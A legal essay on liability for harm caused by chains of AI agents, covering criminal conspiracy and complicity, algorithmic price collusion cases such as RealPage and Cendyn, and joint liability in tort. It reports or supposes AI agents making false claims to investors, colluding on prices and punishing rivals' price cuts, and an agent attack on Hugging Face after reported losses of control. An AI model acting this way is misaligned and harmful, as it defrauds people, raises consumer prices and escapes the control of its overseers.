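Suppose three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, each ask an agent to raise money for a business. In each case the agent recruits other agents, and the group sells investments by making false claims that no human reads. Anna wanted a fraud from the start. Ben did not, but he knew that similar agents had lied to investors before. Clara did not foresee any fraud. All three are customers of a deployer that runs the agents on a provider's model.

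### Conspiracy

In England, section 1 of the Criminal Law Act 1977 makes it a crime to agree with another person on a course of conduct that will necessarily involve an offence if carried out as intended. The offence does not have to happen, and a conditional plan can be enough. In *R v Jackson* (1985), the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping this would get him a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice. American law similarly requires that the defendant knowingly join an agreement to do something unlawful and specifically intend the crime to happen, according to *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for lawyers.

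Anna has the intention, but if she dealt only with agents, she had nobody to agree with. The 1977 Act already excludes an agreement whose only other party is a child below the age of criminal responsibility, so a court is unlikely to count software as a party. Some American states will convict a person of conspiracy for "agreeing" with an undercover officer, because they consider only the defendant's state of mind, but the officer is still a person. The deployer and the provider did agree to supply Anna with a service, but that is not a conspiracy to defraud unless somebody at one of them shared her aim. Ben and Clara never agreed to a crime.

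The agents may well have agreed among themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they made promises and held each other to them. This cannot be a conspiracy either, because none of them is a person. It would be harder to decide a case in which two people both want a fraud and their agents find each other and arrange it. Conspirators need not have met, and companies already make contracts through software, so a prosecutor could argue that the two people agreed through their agents. The defence would reply that neither knew the other existed. (Competition law has its own tests for an agreement.)

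### Complicity

An accessory is someone who helps or encourages another person's crime, and English courts can punish an accessory as though they had committed it. Prosecutors must show that the accessory assisted or encouraged the perpetrator, meant to do so, and knew the essential facts that made the conduct criminal. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997) to show how little encouragement is needed. The court accepted that it would be enough for a man to answer "oh goody" when told that someone is going to kill his wife.

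Anna encouraged her agents, but she can be an accessory only if someone else commits an offence, and an AI agent cannot commit one. English courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent an employee onto the road with a defective tractor hitch, and a trailer broke loose and killed someone. The employee was not guilty because he did not know about the defect, but the court upheld the employer's conviction for procuring the offence. A court could extend this reasoning to AI agents, although the employee, unlike an AI agent, was a person whose driving the law could prohibit.

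Coco (2026) takes a stricter view in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, arguing that if an autonomous system did everything, there is no crime for anyone to assist, unless the law gives machines legal personality and treats them as capable of mens rea. Coco is writing about war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, but the reasoning applies to Anna too.

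If the agents hire a human who knows about the fraud, that person is a perpetrator. The deployer and the provider could then be accessories, but in the United States prosecutors would have to prove that they meant the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited ads to hide that they were for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. A jury convicted three Backpage executives. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A company that offers a general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

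Failing to stop a crime is rarely enough for complicity, but it can be when the person has power over the offender. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), an English court held that a car's owner could be guilty of abetting dangerous driving if he sat beside the driver and did nothing. Krook doubts that a developer is in the same position as the car's owner when somebody else prompts its model. This seems right for a provider that has released its model for others to run. It is less convincing for a deployer that runs the agents on its own servers, can read their messages and can shut them down. Even so, the deployer would have to know what the agents were doing, and there would still be no principal offender, because the agents are not legal persons.

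### Common purpose

People who set out to commit one crime together may also be responsible for a further crime that one of them commits along the way. Since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016), foreseeing the further crime is only evidence that someone intended to help with it. Krook suggests that a user like Anna would be responsible if her agents went on to a larger crime of the same kind that she had foreseen as possible, but that test comes from *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1984 decision that *Jogee* rejected. If Anna thought her agents might turn to blackmail but did not want them to, English law is less likely to hold her responsible than Krook's analysis implies.

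International tribunals have used an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which holds everyone in a common criminal plan responsible for any further crime that was a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. Some scholars would apply this doctrine to the developers, commanders and users of autonomous weapons. Coco is unpersuaded, partly because a developer who finished work years before an attack may never have shared the commander's plan. The doctrine also requires the unplanned act to be a crime, and Coco thinks an act carried out entirely by a machine is not one. The judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have avoided the doctrine, and the court's rule on contributing to group crimes refers to a "group of persons".

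Common purpose does not apply to Ben, Clara, the deployer or the provider. The doctrine extends liability from a planned first crime to a further one, and none of them joined any such plan.

### Innocent agency

Someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty as the perpetrator. In the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murdering the child, although he had not given the child the apple himself.

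This doctrine works well against Anna. She has the guilty mind and her agents carry out the conduct, so a court can combine the two however long the chain is. It can also combine her guilty mind with the conduct of any people the agents hire who do not know what they are part of. Coco objects, on a technical point, that an AI system is itself an instrument rather than a person used like one. On that view, Anna committed the fraud directly, much as if she had sent the messages with an ordinary program. Coco accepts that this makes little practical difference, since Anna is a perpetrator either way.

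The doctrine requires a guilty mind and cannot create one where none exists. Ben did not intend a fraud, and Clara did not even suspect one. The deployer and the provider also lacked criminal intent, unless a court can find it in the company itself. *Operational Agency* describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is poor evidence that the user knew about the copying.

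### What recklessness and negligence can reach

Ben was probably reckless, but whether that makes him a criminal depends on the offence. The British offence of misleading investors covers recklessness, so he could be guilty if a court treated the agents' claims as his own. If his agents had broken into a computer instead, recklessness would probably not be enough. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure unauthorised access.

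American prosecutors have rarely won recklessness cases against companies that make dangerous technology. A Just Security guide recounts that Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted. The guide contrasts this with *People v. Knoller*, in which a woman's dogs killed a neighbour in their apartment building. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents, and the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering someone's life could support a murder conviction.

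Warnings as specific as those in *Knoller* could make a deployer's position much worse. The repeated losses of control that California alleges against OpenAI are a similar history, although nobody died. *Operational Agency* would go further by treating a developer as knowing about any harm identified in its system's own logs. That is a sensible way to judge carelessness in a civil case, but it does not prove recklessness in the usual criminal sense, which requires a person who actually recognised the risk.

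A person can be criminally negligent without being aware of a risk if their conduct falls far below what a reasonable person would do. But English law uses criminal negligence mainly for deaths. Ben and Clara could not be guilty of negligent fraud, and there is no general offence of negligently breaking into computers. If someone had died, Clara's position would depend on whether she missed a danger that was obvious to everyone else or the danger was unforeseeable. In *Crimes without criminals*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) use the term "hard AI crime" for harm that no human planned or could have foreseen. No version of recklessness or negligence covers it.

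Prosecutors may then turn to whichever human was closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who had been watching a streamed programme and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That driver had at least been careless, whereas the nearest human in a chain of agents could be someone an agent hired for one small errand. Krook notes that if the user is untraceable, this may be the only person the police can identify.

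Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and concludes from the 20 outcomes that there is a clear responsibility gap. Only a user who deliberately told an agent to commit a crime is clearly liable. In ten outcomes the party might be liable, depending on matters such as what they knew, and in the other nine they would not be. The count makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of those nine outcomes are for the AI agent itself. It is also normal for a crime to have one guilty party and several innocent ones. The worrying cases are those like Clara's, where there are victims but everyone is innocent.

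### Whether an agent can commit a crime

Coco finds existing international law adequate when people deliberately use AI to commit atrocities, but much less adequate when a system acts on its own. The ICC normally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who recklessly deployed an unreliable weapon might escape conviction there, and one who was only negligent almost certainly would.

The doctrine of superior responsibility comes close to fitting a deployer with many agents. It holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Coco doubts that it applies to AI systems, because they are not subordinates and cannot commit crimes. Some commentators ask whether superior responsibility should instead be a separate offence of neglecting a duty. Coco suggests that it could then develop into a broader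 duty to take feasible precautions, including with AI, though this would require a significant change in the law.

*AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law that is due to produce a book in 2027 or 2028, instead places AI agents in a new category between persons and things. Like young children, they may intentionally do what the criminal law forbids without being blameworthy, so it makes no sense to punish them. But agents, unlike children, can have a mechanism built into their decision-making that deters them from breaking the law. The project would punish only humans who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly.

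Coco's position and the project's lead to the same defendants, but the project's could allow part of the law on complicity to apply. In Germany, for example, an accessory can be guilty if the perpetrator acted intentionally and unlawfully, even if the perpetrator was not to blame. If an agent counted as such a perpetrator, Anna could be its accessory. This would add little, because she is already guilty through innocent agency or as a direct perpetrator, and Ben and Clara would still lack the intention that an accessory needs.

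The proposed duty to build in a compliance mechanism is more useful because it could apply to a deployer or provider that intended no crime. It would work less well in a chain where each agent's step is lawful by itself. An agent that rents an office or collects payments may be unable to tell that other agents have lied to the people paying.

### New offences and the objection from guilt

Mishcon de Reya raise the possibility of a new offence of recklessly or negligently releasing an AI system that can do serious damage to computers. An offence based on recklessness might require that someone released such a system or kept it running, recognised a serious risk that it would do harm, and had no good reason to take that risk. Prosecutors would not have to find an agreement or a guilty perpetrator in the chain of agents, because the crime would be the human decision to release the system or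 keep it running.

Krook proposes several other offences. Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards would be a crime. Users and the people agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable when their agents cause systemic harm, much as chemical companies can be for polluting waterways. Krook concedes that developers have not managed to stop users from bypassing safeguards despite many years of research, so strict liability could punish a company for something nobody yet knows how to prevent.

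The usual objection to strict liability is that it is unjust to punish people who have done nothing blameworthy. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that American due process generally prohibits criminal sanctions "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness". There are exceptions for minor penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. A small fine for a company is easier to defend than prison for a user like Clara, who would be punished mainly for being unlucky.

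The objection is much weaker against an offence of reckless release, because knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's safety is blameworthy. A version based on ordinary negligence is harder to justify, especially if it carries a prison sentence. Both versions would need a narrower definition of a dangerous system, since almost any leading model can now cause cyber harm. Most of the argument in court would probably be about what particular people knew when they released the system.

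Under such an offence, prosecutors in a case like the Hugging Face attack could focus on the decision to resume testing. They would have to show that the people who approved it recognised a serious risk of agents escaping, but not that anyone knew about Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that its leaders had not understood the significance of the earlier communication between agents. Mishcon de Reya expect this argument to be harder for the next company to make, given the attention the attack received.

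A chain of agents released by several companies would be harder to prosecute, because the offence applies to each release separately. If each company had good reason to think its own agent was safe, none of them was reckless, even if the agents went on to commit a fraud together. The victims would have to rely on the civil courts.

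## Pricing algorithms that raise prices together

Civil courts have dealt most directly with joint harm by rivals' software in competition law cases. Many landlords, hotels and online shops now let programs recommend or set their prices. If rivals' programs all arrive at high prices, customers lose money even if nobody told the programs to cooperate. Lawsuits over such software have led to large settlements, but plaintiffs still have to show an agreement between the companies.

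### Why parallel pricing is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that unreasonably restrains trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that all three require some form of agreement, such as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, meaning that it is illegal even without proof that it harmed the market. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

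Competitors can keep prices high without an illegal agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner can see the other's sign and knows that the other would match a price cut within minutes, so neither cuts. Drivers pay more than they would if the stations competed hard, but each owner has made a sensible decision independently. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement therefore need "plus factors" as well as parallel prices. These include a motive to conspire, conduct against a company's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two count for less in a market with few sellers, because they may show only that the sellers are watching each other.

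European Union law goes slightly further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But companies may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

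Companies can be found to have coordinated after only slight contact. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The court allowed judges to presume that an agency which knew about the message had joined in, unless it had taken a step such as publicly distancing itself. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee, but this responsibility doesn't establish that companies coordinated.

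### An example with two sellers

Two online shops sell similar phone cases, which cost them $4 each. Each shop's daily sales are 20, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's price. When both charge $8, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so $8 is the competitive price. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged $12.

| | Price at both shops | Daily sales per shop | Daily profit per shop |
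|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | $8 | 12 | $48 |
| Learned by the programs | $10 | 10 | $60 |
| Fully collusive | $12 | 8 | $64 |

Each shop has an incentive to undercut the $12 price. If one drops to $9 while its rival stays at $12, it earns $85 that day and the rival earns $16.

Pricing programs that respond to each other can remove the temptation to undercut. Suppose two shops' programs have reached a price of $10 by trial and error, and each shop earns $60 a day. One shop could cut its price to $9 and earn $65 for a day. But if the other program reacts by charging $8, and the first has to follow, both shops earn $48 a day until prices recover. The first shop gains $5 once and then loses $12 a day. After enough repetitions, a program will keep its price at $10.

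The two owners would have committed a crime in the United States by agreeing on $10 over the phone, but they have probably done nothing illegal if their programs reached that price without any contact between the owners, even though customers pay the same amount.

### Experiments with pricing programs

The $10 price is made up, but it gives the shops three quarters of the extra profit they could get from full collusion, which is in line with a well-known experiment. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulated markets in which programs learned to set prices by a simple method called Q-learning. Each program chose among 15 prices and kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each one, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. It tried prices at random at first and gradually relied more on its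 estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had designed them to collude.

In the main simulation, each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the fully collusive price was about 1.92. Across a range of settings, two programs typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from collusion. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and had not just stumbled on high prices. Collusion weakened with more sellers, as the share of extra profit captured fell from about 85% with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four.

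Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than 2,000 years of daily price changes, though a company could train its program in a simulation first. According to the review of earlier work in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), whether prices end up competitive depends on whether a program also learns from what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They claim to be the first to test autonomous collusion by such agents, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). The instructions, in ordinary English, told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each agent could see past prices and its own notes.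 Prices rose above the competitive level. When the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above that level. A manager might choose between these two sets of instructions without thinking about competition, so the choice would be poor evidence of an intention to collude.

GPT-4 is out of date, but newer models can behave the same way. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and report one that kept prices above the competitive level in both. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests that collusion is less robust when the sellers differ. It combines a mathematical model with a repeated pricing game between DeepSeek-R1 agents, and varies how patient the agents are and how much they can see of competitors' past prices. In the model, an impatient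 agent makes high prices harder to sustain. In the example of the two shops, an agent that cares little about tomorrow would take the extra $5 today. Real sellers differ in patience, data and software, so experiments with two identical agents probably exaggerate the danger.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local markets with two sellers rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That pattern fits the theory that programs learn not to undercut each other. However, the economists had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices. The review also cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them have faster pricing technology. High prices after sellers adopt software therefore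 don't prove collusion, even in the sense economists use.

### Collusion through a shared supplier

The leading American cases concern rivals who bought software from the same supplier, not separate programs that learned to keep prices high. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, in which the supplier is the hub and its contract with each customer is a spoke. A contract between a software company and a hotel is not price fixing, because the two do not compete. To prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, plaintiffs must show a "rim", which is an agreement among the customers. They can do this with circumstantial evidence, such as evidence that each hotel knew its rivals were supplying private data to the same program and expected them to follow the program's prices.

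The best-known dispute is over RealPage, the largest American supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products collected confidential information from landlords, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to their competitors. Built-in rules called "guardrails" sometimes overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords also discussed pricing strategy at meetings that RealPage hosted.

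The department alleged agreements to share data and to use the software to align prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. Most of its evidence concerned the people who signed the contracts, attended the meetings and designed the guardrails. It also cited RealPage and its customers saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. The department did not have to show that software can form an agreement.

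RealPage and the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement on November 24, 2025. Under its terms, the software may recommend rents using public information and the landlord's own private data but, with narrow exceptions, not competitors' private data. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must let landlords reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025) notes that the deal includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing and requires court approval. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the government was still defending the deal against criticism in May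 2026. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a separate dispute over whether the states can continue their own case.

Renters did better financially in their class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved their settlements in October 2026, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund totals $359,925,000 and the defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether RealPage and the landlords had broken the law.

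The federal settlement deals mainly with the sharing of confidential data, and it lets RealPage's software use public information, such as advertised rents. If rival landlords' programs keep reacting to one another's advertised rents, they could in principle learn to avoid price cuts, much as the programs in the Calvano experiment did.

### Why two hotel cases came out differently

Two federal appeals courts have considered pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn, and reached opposite results. The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided on August 15, 2025, concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The plaintiffs first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge found too little to support this claim, and on appeal the plaintiffs dropped it and argued only that the hotels' separate licences with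 Cendyn had together raised room prices.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. A licence obliged a hotel to pay for the software but did not limit what the hotel could charge for a room. Cendyn advertised that customers accepted its recommendations 90% of the time, but the court thought a hotel might accept them because it trusted them or found them convenient. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but they still have every reason to compete. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in its recommendations to another, and the court said in a footnote that its analysis might have been different if they had.

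The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) describes an unsuccessful attempt to have more of the court's judges rehear the case. The institute criticised the panel for requiring a causal link between the licences and a restraint on the hotel market. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined in April 2026 to review the decision.

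On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated a lawsuit about casino hotels in Atlantic City after a trial judge had dismissed it. Caesars was a defendant in both cases, but these plaintiffs kept their conspiracy claim. They also alleged that Cendyn's software pooled the hotels' private prices and occupancy figures and that every hotel knew this.

The plaintiffs' figures helped them show that the hotels had acted against their self-interest. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. A casino hotel with empty rooms normally has a strong reason to cut its rates, because guests also gamble. The plaintiffs also alleged that staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and that a Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The hotels replied that they had adopted the software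 at different times over 14 years. The court gave this less weight than their continued use of the software during the alleged conspiracy.

The International Center for Law & Economics supported Cendyn and the hotels, asking whether petrol stations using the same spreadsheet formula would also be guilty. The judges answered that a business uses a spreadsheet independently, whereas this software allegedly collected rivals' private information and returned it to them as price recommendations. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under her test, if a man named Bob could not lawfully collect every seller's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably cannot either.

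A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as the main difference between the cases. The abandoned claim matters at least as much, because without it the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the Las Vegas hotels had not agreed with each other. That court accepted that an agreement to follow Cendyn's recommendations would be illegal. The two decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than their results suggest, though Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the issue could reach the Supreme Court. The Atlantic City plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

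In the Ninth Circuit case, the Las Vegas hotels kept the final say over their prices. The court did not decide whether a company restrains trade if it independently gives an outside supplier binding authority to set its prices. That question could become more important with AI agents.

### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), in force since January 1, 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law, to make it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. An algorithm is common if it has two or more users and uses competitor data to set prices or other terms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025), so removing confidential information from the software would not by itself take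 it outside the definition.

Adams James, Ohana and Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, argue that the law bans the same conduct as before but makes lawsuits easier to start. A complaint only has to make an agreement plausible. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. That should help customers who have no access to a supplier's code when they sue. But they still have to prove the agreement later, and it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the relaxed rule.

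AB 325 also makes it illegal to coerce someone into adopting an algorithm's recommended price, which Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats as a new basis for liability. A supplier that punished landlords for rejecting its recommendations might be liable without proof that the landlords had agreed with one another. The two shops selling phone cases would probably not be liable, because each uses its own program and neither coerces the other. Even if both used the same language model, a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement or coercion.

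New York's law covers only residential rents but changes the legal test more. Newsday describes a ban on software that "recommends rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease terms". The ban applies to software that combines data from different landlords, and CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* says the type of data does not matter. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations counts as having made an illegal agreement, even without proof that landlords reached an understanding with each other.

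New York's law took effect in December 2025, and Multifamily Dive calls it the first state ban of its kind. RealPage had already sued to block it, arguing that the law restricts lawful advice and so violates the First Amendment right to free speech (Foley & Lardner, *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules*, 2025). New York asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, and RealPage opposed the request in February (Law360, *RealPage, Inc. v. James*). If RealPage wins, similar bans elsewhere will be vulnerable.

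### Banning the conduct without proof of agreement

Some scholars would go further and prohibit certain pricing even when each seller uses its own program and the sellers have no agreement. High prices harm customers whether or not the sellers communicated. A law that requires proof of an agreement can still reach many human cartels, because people usually have to communicate to coordinate, but programs may not need to. Richard Posner, then a law professor, argued in 1969 that competition law should also cover sellers who keep prices high by tacitly limiting competition.

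One version of this idea is more practical for algorithms, because investigators can test a program in ways they cannot test a manager. In 2018, Joseph Harrington proposed a legal ban on pricing algorithms with collusive properties, such as punishing a rival's price cuts. In the two-shop example, suppose one shop cuts its price to $9. A program that maximizes only today's profit would respond with $8 and earn $56. A program that drops to $6 would earn only $40, which makes sense mainly if it discourages future price cuts. An investigator could see this difference by running both programs against a simulated rival, without needing to find messages between the owners.

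*Operational Agency* also recommends examining an AI system's behavior, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent and its predictions as a proxy for foresight. This could show what a shop owner should have expected from a program, but not that the owner had agreed to anything with a competitor. That element would still be missing under existing law.

The usual reply is that a ban would punish independent, sensible pricing. Donald Turner, another law professor, argued in 1962 that a seller in a small market behaves rationally when it considers how rivals will respond, and that a court could hardly order it to ignore them. The program that stays at $10 because it predicts that its rival will match a cut is doing what the petrol station owner may lawfully do. The shop could avoid liability by charging $8, but it would need its rival's costs and how customers respond to both prices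 to work out that $8 was the right price. A judge would need the same information, and would end up regulating prices. In a 2015 case over text message charges, Posner himself, by then a federal judge, ruled for the phone companies and asked how a seller was supposed to choose a price if tacit collusion were illegal.

This reply is persuasive against a ban on high prices but much weaker against a ban on particular software features. A hotel can compete without its rivals' confidential data, and a shop does not need a program that gives up profit to punish price cuts. Companies can also know in advance which features to avoid. But a language model may price differently when its instructions or competitors change, so an agent that passes a regulator's test could still settle at $10 once it competes with a similar agent in the market.

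A ban on features could support fines against each company separately. Compensation would be harder. Neither program can keep prices at $10 without the other, so the courts would have to decide how much of the customers' loss each shop should pay. Competition law would do little for the hospital, because the three firms involved in its $900,000 loss provide different services and do not compete.

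## Three companies' agents and one loss: joint liability in tort

The hospital's better option is tort law, which has several rules for losses with more than one cause. To test these rules, suppose the hospital asks firm A's purchasing agent to restock surgical equipment. Firm B's logistics agent plans the deliveries and asks firm C's pricing agent for a quote, which turns out to be far too low. The logistics agent books deliveries that nobody can cancel, the purchasing agent commits the hospital to the order, and the hospital loses $900,000.

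Whether the hospital recovers anything depends on what the firms did beforehand. It has a much easier case if all three were careless than if all three were careful. In the careless version, firm A set no spending limit, firm B let its agent act on quotes without confirming them, and firm C knew that its quotes were unreliable for large orders but did not warn anyone.

### One loss with several causes

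In the careless version, the hospital can prove causation fairly easily, because the agents worked in a chain. A spending limit would have stopped the order. If firm B's agent had confirmed the quote, or firm C had warned about it, the hospital would have learned the real price in time. Each lapse passes the "but for" test, because the loss would not have happened without it. A court can treat the lapses as concurrent causes of an indivisible harm and, where joint and several liability applies, hold each firm liable for the whole $900,000.

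The but-for test is more likely to fail when agents contribute to a harm side by side. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, gives the example of three people who each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. The force of any two is enough to push it over. Each can truthfully say the car would have fallen without them, but the *Restatement* treats all three as causes.

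English courts could use the rule on material contribution to damage in the same situation. Courts already use it in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a more general principle, according to Mishcon de Reya. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce discusses the rule in the final version of its legal statement on AI harms, published on July 7, 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Courts and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

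*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed only by people and the other using an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. This version of the example doesn't quite need the special rule. If neither plant's waste was enough by itself, removing either would have prevented the harm, so the ordinary test works. But if three plants each release 40 tonnes and the threshold is 70 tonnes, any two are enough to cross it. No single plant's waste is necessary or sufficient, and all three would escape liability under the ordinary test.

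Agents could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose the hospital's agent had consulted three pricing agents and would have placed the order if any two quotes were low. If all three quotes were too low, each pricing firm could say that its own quote made no difference.

### Firms that act together

People who carry out a wrongful act under a common plan are each liable for all the resulting harm, even if only one of them caused it directly. American lawyers call this concerted action. If two drivers race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, the other driver is liable too. A person is also liable if they know that someone else's conduct is wrongful and give that person substantial help or encouragement.

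The three firms do not meet this test, even in the careless version. They had not planned anything wrongful and did not know about each other's lapses. Their agents cooperated, but only on an ordinary purchase. English law is similarly strict about knowledge. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that someone who helps another person commit a civil wrong is liable as an accessory only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful. If only the agents knew those facts, the hospital would again have to persuade a court to attribute an agent's knowledge to a company.

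OpenAI's agents did act under a common plan when they attacked Hugging Face, but the doctrine would add little there. It serves to make additional defendants liable, and one company owned all the agents.

### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. This rule, known as alternative liability, applies when every defendant was careless but only one caused the harm. The claimant usually has to sue everyone who might have caused it.

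The careless version of the hospital's case does not fit, because all three lapses contributed. It would fit if firm C and a fourth firm, D, had both been careless in quoting prices to firm B's agent, and the agent had used one quote without recording which. The hospital could then sue C and D together, and each would have to prove that its quote was not the one used.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many manufacturers had sold DES, a drug for pregnant women, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later, when most could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed the daughters to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market, and in 1988 it clarified that each company had to pay only in proportion to its share. A company with 10% of the market would pay 10% of the damages, unless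 it proved that it could not have made the pills.

Market-share liability requires products that are interchangeable and equally dangerous. The hospital cannot use it because purchasing, logistics and pricing agents are not interchangeable. It could suit a case where thousands of customers lose money through nearly identical pricing agents and nobody can tell which agent served whom. But if the agents are nearly identical because they run on the same model, the victims could sue the model's provider instead, without needing market shares to identify it.

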